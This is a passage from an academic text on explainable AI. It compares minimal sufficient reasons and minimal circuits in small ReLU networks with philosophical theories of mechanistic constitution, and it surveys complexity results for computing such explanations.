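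The trees have few contrastive explanations because each one comes from a leaf with the opposite answer and consists of features whose values in the input conflict with the path to that leaf. There can therefore be no more contrastive explanations than leaves. The minimal reasons are the minimal hitting sets of these explanations, and there can be many of them because the number of ways to pick a feature from each explanation grows quickly. A feature is relevant if and only if it occurs in some contrastive explanation, so one can find all the relevant features of a tree without listing any minimal reasons.

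According to the survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), programs that list the reasons themselves use adaptations of an algorithm called MARCO for most kinds of model. MARCO repeatedly picks a set of features that its earlier results have not ruled out. If the set is sufficient, MARCO shrinks it to a minimal reason and rules out every other set that contains that reason. If not, MARCO adds features until adding any other would make the set sufficient. The features still outside form a contrastive explanation, and MARCO rules out every subset of the enlarged set.

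At 111, MARCO might start with the empty set and enlarge it to {x1}, whose complement {x2, x3} is a contrastive explanation. It might then pick {x2}, which it cannot enlarge without making it sufficient, so the complement {x1, x3} is another contrastive explanation. The next two sets it picks, {x3} and {x1, x2}, are minimal reasons, and no sets remain to test.

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal reason and contrastive explanation for the predictions of boosted trees, with 50 trees per class, on all the records in six datasets. The average number of minimal reasons per record ranged from 1.8 for the lending data to 59.2 for the German credit data. Listing the explanations for a German credit record took 16.9 seconds on average and 193 seconds at most. So a complete list is sometimes feasible, at least for models of this size.

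Listing the reasons for one input can be harder than listing all the prime implicants of the function, even though the reasons are among them. For decision trees and some related diagrams, de Colnet and Marquis give an algorithm that finds k prime implicants in time polynomial in k and the size of the diagram. They also show that an algorithm that lists the reasons for one input in time polynomial in the length of the list would settle a long-standing open question about listing minimal hitting sets. Filtering the full list of prime implicants doesn't solve this, because the program might have to produce millions of them to find a few that are true of the input.

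### Many circuits in one small network

Circuits in a network can be just as numerous. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria for circuits single out one explanation. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute XOR. The network is small enough to check every circuit, where a circuit is a subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with everything else removed, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data.

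They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that assign every hidden unit a logic gate whose value can be read off from the unit's activation. Often more than one gate fits a unit. For example, a unit that adds x1 and x2 has activation 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

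Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that might carry their intermediate values. To test a candidate location, they replaced the activations there with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 locations that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

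Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. The counts of interpreted circuits are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the components. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was not statistically significant beyond four gates.

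We can't tell from the figures how many minimal circuits there are, because the 85 circuits in the XOR network only had to be faithful and some may contain superfluous parts. In the six-gate XOR network from the earlier sections, 16 sets of gates are faithful, but only five of them are subset-minimal.

Whether two explanations conflict also depends on what is claimed for them. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. But two circuits can both be sufficient without contradiction, as {h1} and {h2} are in the power network at 111. They conflict only if someone presents each as the whole mechanism. Two interpretations conflict more directly if the same unit computes AND under one and OR under the other.

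Méloux and colleagues conclude that the current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. They doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra unit is a weak reason to dismiss a very different explanation, and sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They consider the pragmatic view that uniqueness is unnecessary as long as an explanation lets people predict or control the network. They also suggest that those who want uniqueness could adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify every omission causally.

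Stricter criteria might still leave several explanations, but a smaller family could be enough for a given purpose. Shrinking a network requires only one faithful circuit. Finding which units can contribute requires the members of every minimal circuit, and disabling a behaviour requires breaking every circuit that can produce it.

### Necessary circuits

To disable a behaviour, one has to remove at least one unit from every sufficient circuit. Adolfi and colleagues call a set of units whose removal does this a necessary circuit.

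The sufficient circuits need not have a unit in common, although a figure caption in the same paper describes necessary circuits as units shared by all minimal sufficient circuits. In the power network at 111, the minimal sufficient circuits {h1} and {h2} share no unit, and {h1, h2} is a necessary circuit. In the six-gate network, a necessary circuit must contain v1, which is sufficient alone, and at least one gate from each of the four minimal pairs, such as {v2, v4}. The smallest necessary circuits are therefore {v1, v2, v3} and {v1, v4, v5}. No gate belongs to all five minimal sufficient circuits.

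The shortcuts for features can fail here, because circuits are not monotone under zeroing:

- Necessity: for a feature, the fact that the whole six-gate network fails without v1 would prove that v1 is in every minimal set, but {v2, v4} does not contain it.
- Relevance: in the ReLU example whose output is relu(x) – relu(x) + x, all three hidden units together are faithful, and removing the second one breaks the network. For a feature this would be a witness of relevance. But the only minimal circuits are the first unit alone and the third unit alone, so the second belongs to none.

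Even if removing a component breaks the network, the component may not belong to every minimal circuit, or to any of them.

### What one reported circuit leaves out

Under the regularity theory, a part can be a constituent if it occurs in any disjunct of the minimal theory. In the power network, the minimal theory for a positive output is h1 OR h2, so both hidden units satisfy the regularity theory's first two conditions. A search for one minimal set at input 111 returns only one of these units. At 110, the search can only return {h1}, even if repeated, because the nuclear plant is down. The regularity theory therefore requires all the minimal sets from all the inputs.

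A function may also have more than one minimal theory. Let h be true when x1, x2 and x3 are not all equal. It has six prime implicants, and either of these disjunctions covers all six rows in which h is true:

- x1(NOT x2) OR x2(NOT x3) OR x3(NOT x1)
- x2(NOT x1) OR x3(NOT x2) OR x1(NOT x3)

Neither disjunction has a superfluous conjunction, since each conjunction covers two rows that the other two miss. But x1 = 1 is paired with x2 = 0 in the first disjunction and with x3 = 0 in the second, so the table does not determine which factors work together.

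All minimal theories of a function contain the same literals, provided that every combination of values can occur. Suppose x1 is in some prime implicant. Then there must be two inputs that differ only in x1, where the function is true when x1 = 1 and false when x1 = 0. Otherwise x1 could be dropped from the implicant. Any disjunction that gives the correct value for both inputs must include a conjunction that is true of the first and false of the second. That conjunction must contain x1, so x1 appears in every minimal theory of the function.

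This argument fails when some combinations never occur, as in a network that runs undisturbed. In the four real runs of the six-gate network, the output is 1 exactly when v1 is 1, so v1 alone is a minimal theory. But the output is also 1 exactly when v2 and v4 differ, so v2(NOT v4) OR v4(NOT v2) is another minimal theory, which shares no gate with the first. In either conjunction, v3 can replace v2 and v5 can replace v4, which gives 17 minimal theories in total. Each of v1 to v5 occurs in at least one of them, so all five satisfy the first two conditions of Harbecke's definition. A search for the smallest circuit would report v1 and omit the other four.

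## Whether minimal sufficient sets are constituents

A search for the smallest circuit can miss constituents. It is less clear whether the parts that such searches do return are constituents. An argument that they are has four steps:

1. A constituent of a phenomenon is a part whose activity occurs in a minimally sufficient condition, and this condition is a disjunct of a minimal theory of the phenomenon.
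2. Prime implicants are minimally sufficient conditions.
3. The algorithms of formal explainable AI compute prime implicants of a network's behaviour over the network's parts.
4. So the algorithms find constituents.

Like the comparison as a whole, this argument is a reconstruction.

Step 2 is true by definition. Step 1 leaves out Harbecke's third condition, on where the parts and the phenomenon are in space and time, and this omission matters. A prime implicant need not be a disjunct of a minimal theory (x2x3 was not one for the function g), but this is a minor problem because, when every combination of values can occur, each literal of a prime implicant appears in every minimal theory. The parts therefore qualify even if the set does not. Most of the doubt concerns step 3, because the algorithms differ in what they vary and in what they guarantee.

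### From input features to units

Most of these algorithms work on input features, which come from outside the network. One reply is to run the same algorithm on a hidden layer, since the layers above it form a classifier with the hidden activations as its features. For the power network at 111, this gives the minimal sufficient reasons {h1} and {h2}.

The reply works, with one complication. A Boolean feature has two values, but a hidden unit's activation can take a great many, and an exact value may never recur. The regularity theory is about types of activity that do recur, such as "NMDA receptors become active", and a range is closer to such a type than a single number is. In the power network, the output is positive whenever h1 is above 0.5 and h2 is not negative, so "h1 is above 0.5" is also sufficient. Verifiers can prove claims about ranges, so the sufficient conditions can be stated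 as ranges instead of exact values.

A reason found at one input is a generalisation that every input with these values gets this output. The input only determines which prime implicants are true. This answers one possible further objection, that the algorithms explain one input at a time whereas constitution is general. The generalisation can be very narrow, though. If a verifier has checked only the images within 0.01 of one photograph, the result covers little more than that photograph.

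### Presence and activity

Harbecke's definition concerns activities that occur. A search for a circuit varies something else, namely whether a component is there at all.

The same distinction exists for features, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes it explicit. For each feature i there is a Boolean variable si, which is 1 if one holds the feature at its actual value and 0 if one leaves it free. The function σ of these variables is 1 when the fixed features are sufficient for the prediction, and the minimal sufficient reasons are the prime implicants of σ. For the power example at 111,

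σ = (s1 AND s2) OR s3.

This has the same form as f, but x1 = 1 means that the wind farm is operational, while s1 = 1 means that someone is holding the value of x1 fixed.

Because σ is monotone, its prime implicants contain no negations. The same paper proves that each of them is essential, meaning that it alone covers some row of the table for σ, namely the row in which exactly its own features are fixed. So σ has a single minimal theory, and every minimal reason is a disjunct of it. For g at 111, σ is (s1 AND s2) OR (s2 AND s3), and neither disjunct is superfluous, although x2x3 is superfluous in the theory of g itself.

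Replacing f with σ therefore satisfies Harbecke's first two conditions, but it changes what we are seeking the constituents of. That these features are sufficient for the prediction is a logical fact about the classifier. It does not happen anywhere in the network, so it has no mechanism and no constituents.

In circuits, a component's presence is physical, because a researcher actually runs the network without it. The faithfulness test Φ can then serve as a Boolean function of which components are present. In the six-gate network with left-out gates set to zero, eight combinations of v1 to v5 pass, and any two differ in at least two gates. The Quine–McCluskey procedure merges only rows that differ in one variable, so it merges none of these. Every prime implicant of Φ therefore mentions all five gates. One is "v1 is present, and v2, v3, v4 and v5 are absent". Another is "all five are present",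 although {v1, …, v5} is not a subset-minimal circuit.

So step 3 is false for circuits under zeroing. The circuit {v1} is only part of a prime implicant, which also requires the absence of four gates that are present and active whenever the network runs normally. If the left-out components can take any value, the test is monotone, so the prime implicants of Φ contain no absences and are exactly the subset-minimal circuits.

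The members of a circuit are present rather than active, so philosophers who count only activities as constituents would exclude them. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, argues that this restriction comes from an old and unjustified prejudice that only changes can be causes. Mechanisms also need standing conditions, which are parts that stay the same while the mechanism operates. He thinks the experiments that identify active constituents can identify these too.

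Craver and his co-authors give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals. It does not respond to pedalling, but the bicycle would not move without it. The biases and weights of a trained network are like this. Changing the output unit's bias in the power network from –0.5 to +0.5 would make the network output "true" for every input. Deleting a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so a unit's presence is also a standing condition.

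Baumgartner and Casini object to counting standing conditions as constituents. If every standing condition between pedalling and moving counts, then so do gravity, temperature and the friction of the road. Excluding these requires restricting constituents to parts of the bicycle. Craver and his co-authors cannot impose this restriction, because they no longer treat a phenomenon as something that a whole object does. The restriction poses no difficulty for a neural network, because the wiring diagram is a complete list of parts. Counting standing conditions is therefore easier to defend for networks than for bicycles.

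The presence of units and their activity also correspond to different phenomena. If h1 is active, the output is positive in that run. If h1 and h2 are both present, the network computes f on all eight inputs. Baumgartner and Casini draw a similar contrast for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Tapping the worm on the head changes the input to its movement, but changing how its movement depends on its input would require rewiring its brain. Deleting units is a way of rewiring a network, so a faithfulness test over many inputs is an experiment on the relation between input and output, whereas a set of sufficient activations explains a single output. Kaiser's complaint that neuroscientists do not usually explain capacities applies only to the relation.

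### Why late layers crowd out the rest

The output unit's activation guarantees the output but does not explain it, and nearly the same is true of the layer before it. This becomes a serious problem for activities if an algorithm may choose among all the units of a network.

If the units outside a set can take any values independently of each other, a minimal set never contains a unit earlier than those that feed the output directly. An earlier unit can affect the output only through those last units, and each of them is either already held fixed or free to take any value. In the power network, {x1, x2} is not sufficient because h1 and h2 can be set to 0 while x1 and x2 are both 1. If the output unit is also a candidate, the only minimal set is its own activation.

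If we consider only the combinations that occur in undisturbed runs, units from the early layers still appear in minimal sets. For input 110, the minimal sets are {x1, x2}, {h1} and the output unit. But each set lies within a single layer. A layer is what Harbecke calls a slice, so his method would also give each layer a separate condition.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, comes close to this problem from the theory of causal models. He distinguishes several kinds of sufficiency:

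- Weak sufficiency: setting the variables guarantees the outcome as long as nobody interferes with anything else.
- Direct sufficiency: setting the variables guarantees the outcome whatever anyone does to the others. Beckers identifies this with prime-implicant explanations.
- Strong sufficiency: setting the variables guarantees the outcome as long as nobody manipulates the members of a stated set N.

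In the power network with all its units, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are weakly sufficient for a positive output but not directly sufficient. They are strongly sufficient if N contains h1 and the output unit, because h1 is then 1 and the output is positive whatever the values of x3 and h2. The inputs and N together form a route through the network, which a directly sufficient set cannot. Beckers introduces N so that people who act on an explanation know what they must leave alone, but including N also keeps the early layers in the explanation.

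Another remedy is to require a route from input to output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a causal graph with a path from the input to a variable whose value matches the network's output on a stated set of inputs. It drops minimality because finding minimal circuits is intractable, and acknowledges that a graph therefore remains a circuit when someone adds a variable that contributes nothing. This gives up too much for the regularity theory, which relies on minimality to exclude idle parts.

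Circuits may not need the extra requirement, because a component in a circuit computes its value from whatever reaches it, rather than being held at a value. Suppose we add a second hidden layer to the power network, where b1 copies h1, b2 copies h2, and the output unit now reads b1 and b2. If we look for sufficient activations at 110 and let everything else vary between 0 and 1, the only minimal set (leaving aside the output unit) is {b1}. If we look for a circuit at 110 under the same rule, {b1} fails because h1 may be 0 and b1 would copy it, and {h1} fails because b1 may be 0. The only minimal circuit is {h1, b1}, which runs from the input to the output. Its two members are rather like Beckers' N, since the input guarantees the output as long as nothing disturbs them.

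This depends on the replacement values varying widely. With a narrow range, {b1} passes the test, and so does the empty circuit, as at 111 in the power network. Something similar can happen in models of nervous systems. *ApproxBrain* (2026) certifies sufficient sets of neurons in models built from animals' wiring diagrams. In a model of a ventral nerve cord (an insect's counterpart to the spinal cord) with only excitatory connections, the interface alone reproduced most of the response, so a nearly empty circuit was sufficient. The search did no better than removing neurons at random.

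The method did much better on a simulator of walking. A 148-neuron circuit published by other researchers passed the test, but no set of 146 or 147 neurons reached by deleting neurons from it did. Three of its interneurons, which connect other neurons, were individually necessary, and neurons of the same type on the other side of the body could not replace them. Changing only the task changed which neurons were required, which fits Kaiser's point that what counts as a component depends on the phenomenon.

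### Cause or constituent

Suppose a search returns {h1} at 110. Whether the activity of h1 helps to make up what the network does or merely causes the output depends on the phenomenon.

If the phenomenon is the positive output, h1 is a cause rather than a constituent. It is active earlier and elsewhere, so it fails the first half of Harbecke's third condition, and only the output unit is in the right place. If the phenomenon is the whole run, from the arrival of the input to the output, then h1 is active within it. Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* gives an example with the same structure. When someone touches a mimosa, cells at the base of its leaves release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Each step causes the next, and together they constitute the movement of the leaves. Likewise,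 the activity of units in one layer can cause activity in the next, while the units jointly make up the run.

The logical form does not settle whether minimal sufficient sets are constituents, because the same form has long been used to define causes. In law, Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect, which is very close to Mackie's INUS condition. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, expresses Wright's test in structural equations, which state how each variable gets its value from others. A set of values is sufficient for an effect if the effect's equation yields that effect whatever values the remaining variables take. This is the definition of an implicant, applied to causes. Wright insists that causal sufficiency runs from cause to effect, a direction that logical sufficiency lacks.

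For input features, the causal reading has a theorem behind it. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, start from a definition on which some variables having certain values is a "sufficient cause" of an outcome if:

1. the variables have these values and the outcome occurs;
2. at least one of them belongs to an actual cause of the outcome;
3. setting the variables to these values brings about the outcome in every context;
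4. no proper subset of them does all this.

An actual cause is, roughly, a minimal set of variables such that changing them would have prevented the outcome, if necessary with some other variables held at their actual values. Chockler and Halpern prove that condition 2 follows from the other three when the candidate variables do not affect each other, can take any combination of values, include every variable that directly affects the output, and could have had values that prevent the outcome. Pixels meet these requirements under the usual assumptions about image classifiers, so a minimal sufficient reason over pixels is a sufficient cause.

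The theorem is a causal analogue of the duality between reasons and contrastive explanations. When features do not affect each other, the actual causes are the contrastive explanations. At input 111 in the power example, {x3} is sufficient, and x3 belongs to the actual cause {x1, x3}.

The theorem fails when the variables affect each other. In Chockler and Halpern's example, A copies B, and C is 1 if A or B is 1. Suppose all three are 1. Then A = 1 is minimally sufficient for C = 1, but it isn't part of any actual cause. Setting only A to 0 leaves C at 1 because B is still 1, and setting only B to 0 makes A and C 0 too. The same can happen with hidden units if a connection skips a layer, so that the output depends directly on both a unit and its copy. Across layers, then, a minimally sufficient activity might not be a cause, let alone a constituent.

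Pixels can also depend on each other. Chockler and Halpern give an example in which turning on one pixel turns off another, and the image counts as active if either is on. They note that no current approach to explaining image classifiers seems to deal with such dependencies.

Baumgartner and Casini also doubt the regularity theory itself. In a footnote to their 2025 paper, they suspect that Harbecke's account analyses constitution so much like causation that it does not define a distinctly non-causal relation, though they do not argue the point in detail. If they are right, running the algorithms on hidden units gives no evidence of anything beyond causation. That would not be a problem for Bert Leuridan, who argues that constitution is a special form of causation that runs in both directions.

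### Coupling instead of sufficiency

The alternative that Baumgartner and Casini favour is the No De-Coupling theory, which they introduced in 2017. It turns their objection to Craver's original test, that nobody can change a phenomenon without also directly changing its constituents, into a definition of constitution. According to Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, the constituents of a phenomenon are the members of a set of its parts such that:

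- every cause of the phenomenon is also a cause of at least one member;
- no member can be dropped without losing this property;
- the property survives however many further causes one takes into account.

Their example is a moving car. Starting the engine also starts the air conditioning, and an accident can stop the car and dent its ashtray. But neither the air conditioning nor the ashtray belongs in the set, because every cause that acts on the car's movement also acts on the engine, the transmission or the wheels.

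The No De-Coupling theory also has a minimality requirement, but it differs from the one in the regularity theory. Let ψ be 1 when at least one hidden unit of the power network is active. Every change in ψ involves a change in h1 or h2. The set {h1} is not enough, because setting h2 to 1 at the input 000 changes ψ without changing h1. So the minimally coupled set is {h1, h2}, whereas the minimal sufficient sets for ψ = 1 are {h1} and {h2}. A minimally coupled set has to share a member with the effects of every cause of the phenomenon, which makes it a hitting set. In this case it is also the smallest necessary circuit at 111. The two theories agree here on which units are constituents, but an algorithm built for the No De-Coupling theory would have to search for necessary circuits instead of sufficient ones.

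Networks can have a counterpart to the air conditioning, which is a problem for the regularity theory. Suppose the power network had a third hidden unit that computed the same value as h1 but fed into nothing, like the idle gate that passed the test on real runs. This unit would also meet Harbecke's first two conditions and the first half of his third, because it can replace h1 in a minimal theory and is active inside the network between input and output. A verifier that varies the units independently rejects the third unit, because setting it to 1 while h1 and h2 are 0 leaves the output negative. On this point the computation is a better test than the definition applied to undisturbed runs.

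Baumgartner and Casini use "abductive" in the title of their 2017 paper to refer to inference to the best explanation, which is unrelated to abductive explanations of classifiers. A model with constitution and a model with only common causes predict the same data in any one experiment. Repeated failures to separate the phenomenon from its parts favor the model with constitution, because it explains those failures. The inference is never conclusive, and Baumgartner and Casini hold that no experiment could decide the matter even in ideal conditions. An abductive explanation of a network's output, by contrast, comes with a proof.

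### Patched runs as interventions

A manipulationist could also defend step 4 without the regularity theory, by arguing that a patched run is an intervention and that interventions show which parts belong to a mechanism.

Patching does fit the standard definition of an intervention remarkably well. The definition comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose theory of causation Craver used. It has four requirements, which setting h1 to 0 in the power network meets as follows:

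- The intervention causes the value of h1.
- It overrides the other causes, so that h1 no longer depends on x1 and x2.
- It affects the output only through h1.
- It is independent of other causes of the output, such as h2, provided that the researcher does not choose it by looking at them.

The last requirement can fail for a single unit when all the left-out units take their values from one other input. In the six-gate network, v2 and v3 then always change together, so the intervention is on the pair.

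But Baumgartner and Casini argue that whenever one can cleanly change one variable and thereby change another, the first causes the second. If they are right, being able to easily patch a unit and see the output change is evidence that the unit causes the output, not that it is a constituent.

Craver and his co-authors have an answer, since for them a constituent is whatever lies causally between input and output. Their test of 2021 has three experiments and a matching requirement, and a researcher can run all of it on h1 in a few seconds:

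- Present 110 and block h1. The output changes from true to false.
- Present 000 and set h1 to 1. The output becomes true.
- Present 110 and record h1. It is 1 when the output is true.
- The value of h1 in the second and third experiments is the same.

So h1 is a constituent by this test. In the network that computes relu(x) – relu(x) + x, where the phenomenon is that an input of 1 produces an output of 1, the first and third hidden units pass every part of the test. The second fails because setting it to 1 at the input 0 gives an output of –1. These results match the minimal circuits under zeroing, which also leave out the second unit. The second unit could still be a constituent, though, because the test can never rule a part out.

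"Causally between" is also ambiguous, as Baumgartner and Casini point out. It can mean that a part lies on a path from input to output, or that influence can travel along this path. They illustrate the difference with finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Hair grows when testosterone is below some threshold. If the drug cannot push testosterone below the threshold, there is a path from the drug to hair growth but no influence along it. A ReLU has such a threshold. In the power network, if x2 is 0, the sum x1 + x2 – 1 is never positive, so h1 stays at 0 whatever the value of x1. On these inputs, h1 is on a path from x1 to the output, but x1 has no influence on the output through h1.

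A search for minimal circuits over those inputs returns {h2} and leaves out h1, so it follows the stricter meaning, on which influence must travel through the part. The 2021 test can miss this distinction. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with three background conditions in which each of the three experiments succeeds under a different condition, although influence never travels through the part under any of them. The standard remedy is to change the input while blocking the other routes, which in a network can be done by freezing every other hidden unit at its old value. If the input changes from 010 to 110 with h2 frozen at 0, the output changes from false to true, so the influence must go through h1.

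Kistler's own proposal has two steps, which suits networks. He agrees that experiments reveal only causal relations. For each part, a researcher first establishes that the input affects it, that it affects the output, and that it is an intermediary between them. The researcher then adds constitution to the model if the part is inside the system and acts after the input and before the output. Kistler's example is a touch-sensitive neuron in a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. In the power network, h1 passes both steps.

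The second step matters to Kistler because he thinks that reducing constitution to causal betweenness leaves only one long chain at the lowest level. Larger parts and the whole mechanism would then be convenient labels for stretches of that chain. A sceptic could say the same of attention heads and the other components into which researchers divide a network. Kistler answers that biologists stimulate and measure whole worms and large parts of worms as well as single neurons, and that what people can manipulate is real. His answer carries over to networks, because researchers can patch a whole attention head at once. Kistler leaves open whether his analysis applies beyond biology, for instance to epidemics.

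Interpretability researchers assume the comparison with mechanisms more often than they argue for it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which applies ideas about good explanations from the philosophy of science, treats dividing a network into circuits as natural, as it is in neuroscience. It specifies a circuit through a correspondence between the network and a causal model that people understand, and it requires minimality, meaning that a circuit should contain no components its function does not need. This makes the relation between circuit and network causal. The paper also observes that researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and seldom ask how circuits for related tasks share components. A regularity theorist would have to ask this, because the regularity definition of constitution needs the whole disjunction.

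### Which conditions the computations satisfy

The table compares four kinds of computation against Harbecke's three conditions, with the third split into two parts. The phenomenon is the run from input to output.

| Condition | Input features | Activations in one hidden layer | Circuit, other units at zero | Circuit, other units varying freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | yes | yes, if the rest of the layer varies freely | only together with the absence of the other units | yes, but for presence |
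| In a minimally necessary disjunction | after a search over all inputs | after a search over all inputs | only with the absences added | after listing all minimal circuits |
| Parts lie within the phenomenon | no, if the features come from outside | yes | yes | yes |
| Phenomenon lies within the parts | no | no, a layer covers only one stage | if the circuit connects input to output | yes, counting the input and output units |

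Sufficient activations in a hidden layer fit the part of the definition that concerns activity, but no single layer contains the whole run. One could fix this by applying the last condition to all the layers together, much as Harbecke combines the conditions for several slices. Circuits under zeroing can extend from input to output, but they don't fit the part about activity, because they are sufficient only in a network without the other units.

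Minimal circuits whose left-out units vary freely come closest to being sets of constituents. If the regularity theory is right and if, as Kistler holds, standing conditions can be constituents, then the members of such a circuit are constituents of the network's run, and step 4 holds for them. A philosopher who accepts only activities as constituents could use the circuit to select the units and then cite their activities in the run. Baumgartner and Casini could accept the same list of units and still deny that sufficiency makes them constituents.

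## How hard minimal sufficient sets are to compute

Even if the members of a minimal circuit are constituents, we still have to find the circuit. The digit network with 34 neurons has about 17 billion sets of neurons, and each additional neuron doubles that number. A good algorithm may be able to skip most of them. But complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, can show that some problems have no fast algorithm that handles every case, provided that certain widely held conjectures are true.

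### The classes and the questions they match

An algorithm counts as efficient if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square or the cube. The problems that have an efficient algorithm form the class P. Running a network on one input is in P. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no features is not efficient, because there are 2^n combinations, about a million for 20 features and about 10^18 for 60.

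NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check efficiently. One such question is whether any input agrees with v on a set S of features but gives a different output. The certificate is that input, which shows that S is not sufficient, and checking it takes one run of the network.

coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. Whether S is a sufficient reason belongs here, since a single counterexample proves that it is not. Nobody knows an equally short proof that S is sufficient which would work for every network.

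A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answers. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would therefore give efficient algorithms for all of NP and coNP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), and the hardness results below depend on this or on similar conjectures.

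Deciding whether v has a sufficient reason with at most k features is more complicated. It means deciding whether *there is* a set of k features such that *for all* ways to fill in the others the output stays the same. The set alone is no longer a good certificate, because checking it is itself a coNP question. Questions with this "there is … such that for all …" structure form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. A computer that could answer any NP question in one step could check a given set in one step, but it would still have to search through the sets.

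The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the ways to fill in the features outside a given set that leave the output unchanged. Probabilistic sufficiency depends on this number. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether the number is greater than zero, which is already NP-complete for many problems.

A problem can be hard in general but manageable when some quantity k is small. It is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the input, f can grow arbitrarily fast, and the exponent c does not depend on k. For example, one can find k nodes that touch every edge of a graph in about 2^k × n steps. Computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists for finding a clique, a set of k nodes that are all connected to one another. Problems at least as hard as the clique problem in this sense are called W[1]-hard. For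 circuits, the natural question is whether the search gets easier when the network has few layers or the circuit has few units.

### Checking, finding and counting reasons

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) determined how hard four questions are to answer for decision trees, perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons that classify inputs with yes-or-no features. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold. The multilayer perceptrons are the layered ReLU networks of the earlier sections.

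| Question about an input | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | second-level complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many ways to fill in the other features give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

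To check whether a set is sufficient for a decision tree, one can delete the branches that contradict the fixed values and see whether the remaining leaves all have the same answer. The hard part is choosing the set. Barceló and colleagues show this with a reduction from the problem of whether a directed graph without cycles has k nodes such that every other node receives an arrow from at least one of them. They build a tree for which the sufficient reasons of one input correspond exactly to those sets of nodes.

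Smallest sufficient reasons are easy to compute for perceptrons because each feature contributes to the sum separately. The power example is a perceptron, since f is 1 exactly when x1 + x2 + 2x3 is at least 2. To find a smallest reason at 111, one calculates how much fixing each feature raises the lowest possible sum, which is 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and 2 for x3. One then fixes features in decreasing order of this number until the lowest possible sum reaches the threshold. Here x3 alone is enough. No other set of the same size can raise the lowest possible sum further, because the features that raise it most are fixed first.

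For multilayer perceptrons even checking is hard, because ReLU units can imitate logic gates. With inputs of 0 and 1, relu(1 – x) computes NOT, and relu(x1 + … + xn – (n – 1)) computes AND. Together they give OR, so one can efficiently turn any logical formula into a network that computes it. Now take the problem of deciding if a formula is a tautology, true under every assignment, which is coNP-complete. The reduction has three steps:

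1. Build a network that computes the formula.
2. Run it on the input where every feature is 0. If the output is "false", the formula is not a tautology.
3. Otherwise, check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for the output "true". It is sufficient exactly when no assignment makes the formula false.

An efficient check for sufficiency would therefore also be an efficient test for tautologies. The reduction only uses the empty set, so checking sufficiency is hard even when the set being checked is always empty.

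Finding a smallest reason also requires choosing the set. The problem belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy because one can guess the set and then check it with a coNP question. To show that it is complete for that level, Barceló and colleagues start from a problem that Christopher Umans classified in 2001. Given a disjunction of conjunctions and one of those conjunctions, called the core, the problem is to decide whether at most k literals of the core imply the whole formula. Building a network for the formula, choosing an input that makes the core true, and looking for a reason with at most k features does not solve Umans's problem, because the reason may use features outside the core. In the power example, the formula is (x1 AND x2) OR x3, the core is x1x2, and k = 1. Neither x1 nor x2 implies the formula alone, so the answer to Umans's problem is no, but the input 111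 has the one-feature reason {x3}.

Barceló and colleagues avoid this by making k + 1 copies of every variable outside the core and requiring all the resulting copies of the formula to hold:

((x1 AND x2) OR x3) AND ((x1 AND x2) OR x3′).

A reason that relies on x3 must now also fix x3′, which exceeds the limit of one feature. In general, a set of at most k features cannot include a copied feature from each of the k + 1 copies, so in at least one copy only features from the core are available.

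The third row of the table concerns the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. The reduction turns a graph into a formula that is true exactly when every edge has at least one end node set to 1. The formula is false when every feature is 0. The smallest number of features that must change to make it true is the smallest number of nodes that together touch every edge, and finding that number is a classic NP-complete problem.

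Counting is #P-complete for both perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons, but it is still easier for perceptrons. If the weights and bias are whole numbers that are not too large, an efficient algorithm can count exactly for a perceptron, whereas counting for multilayer perceptrons remains #P-complete. Whatever the weights, an efficient algorithm can also estimate a perceptron's count to within any chosen percentage. An efficient algorithm that did this for multilayer perceptrons could distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, and so decide whether a formula can be true. Sampling can still estimate the share of cases, but a small absolute error in the share can be a huge relative error in the count.

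### Why a subset-minimal reason is cheaper

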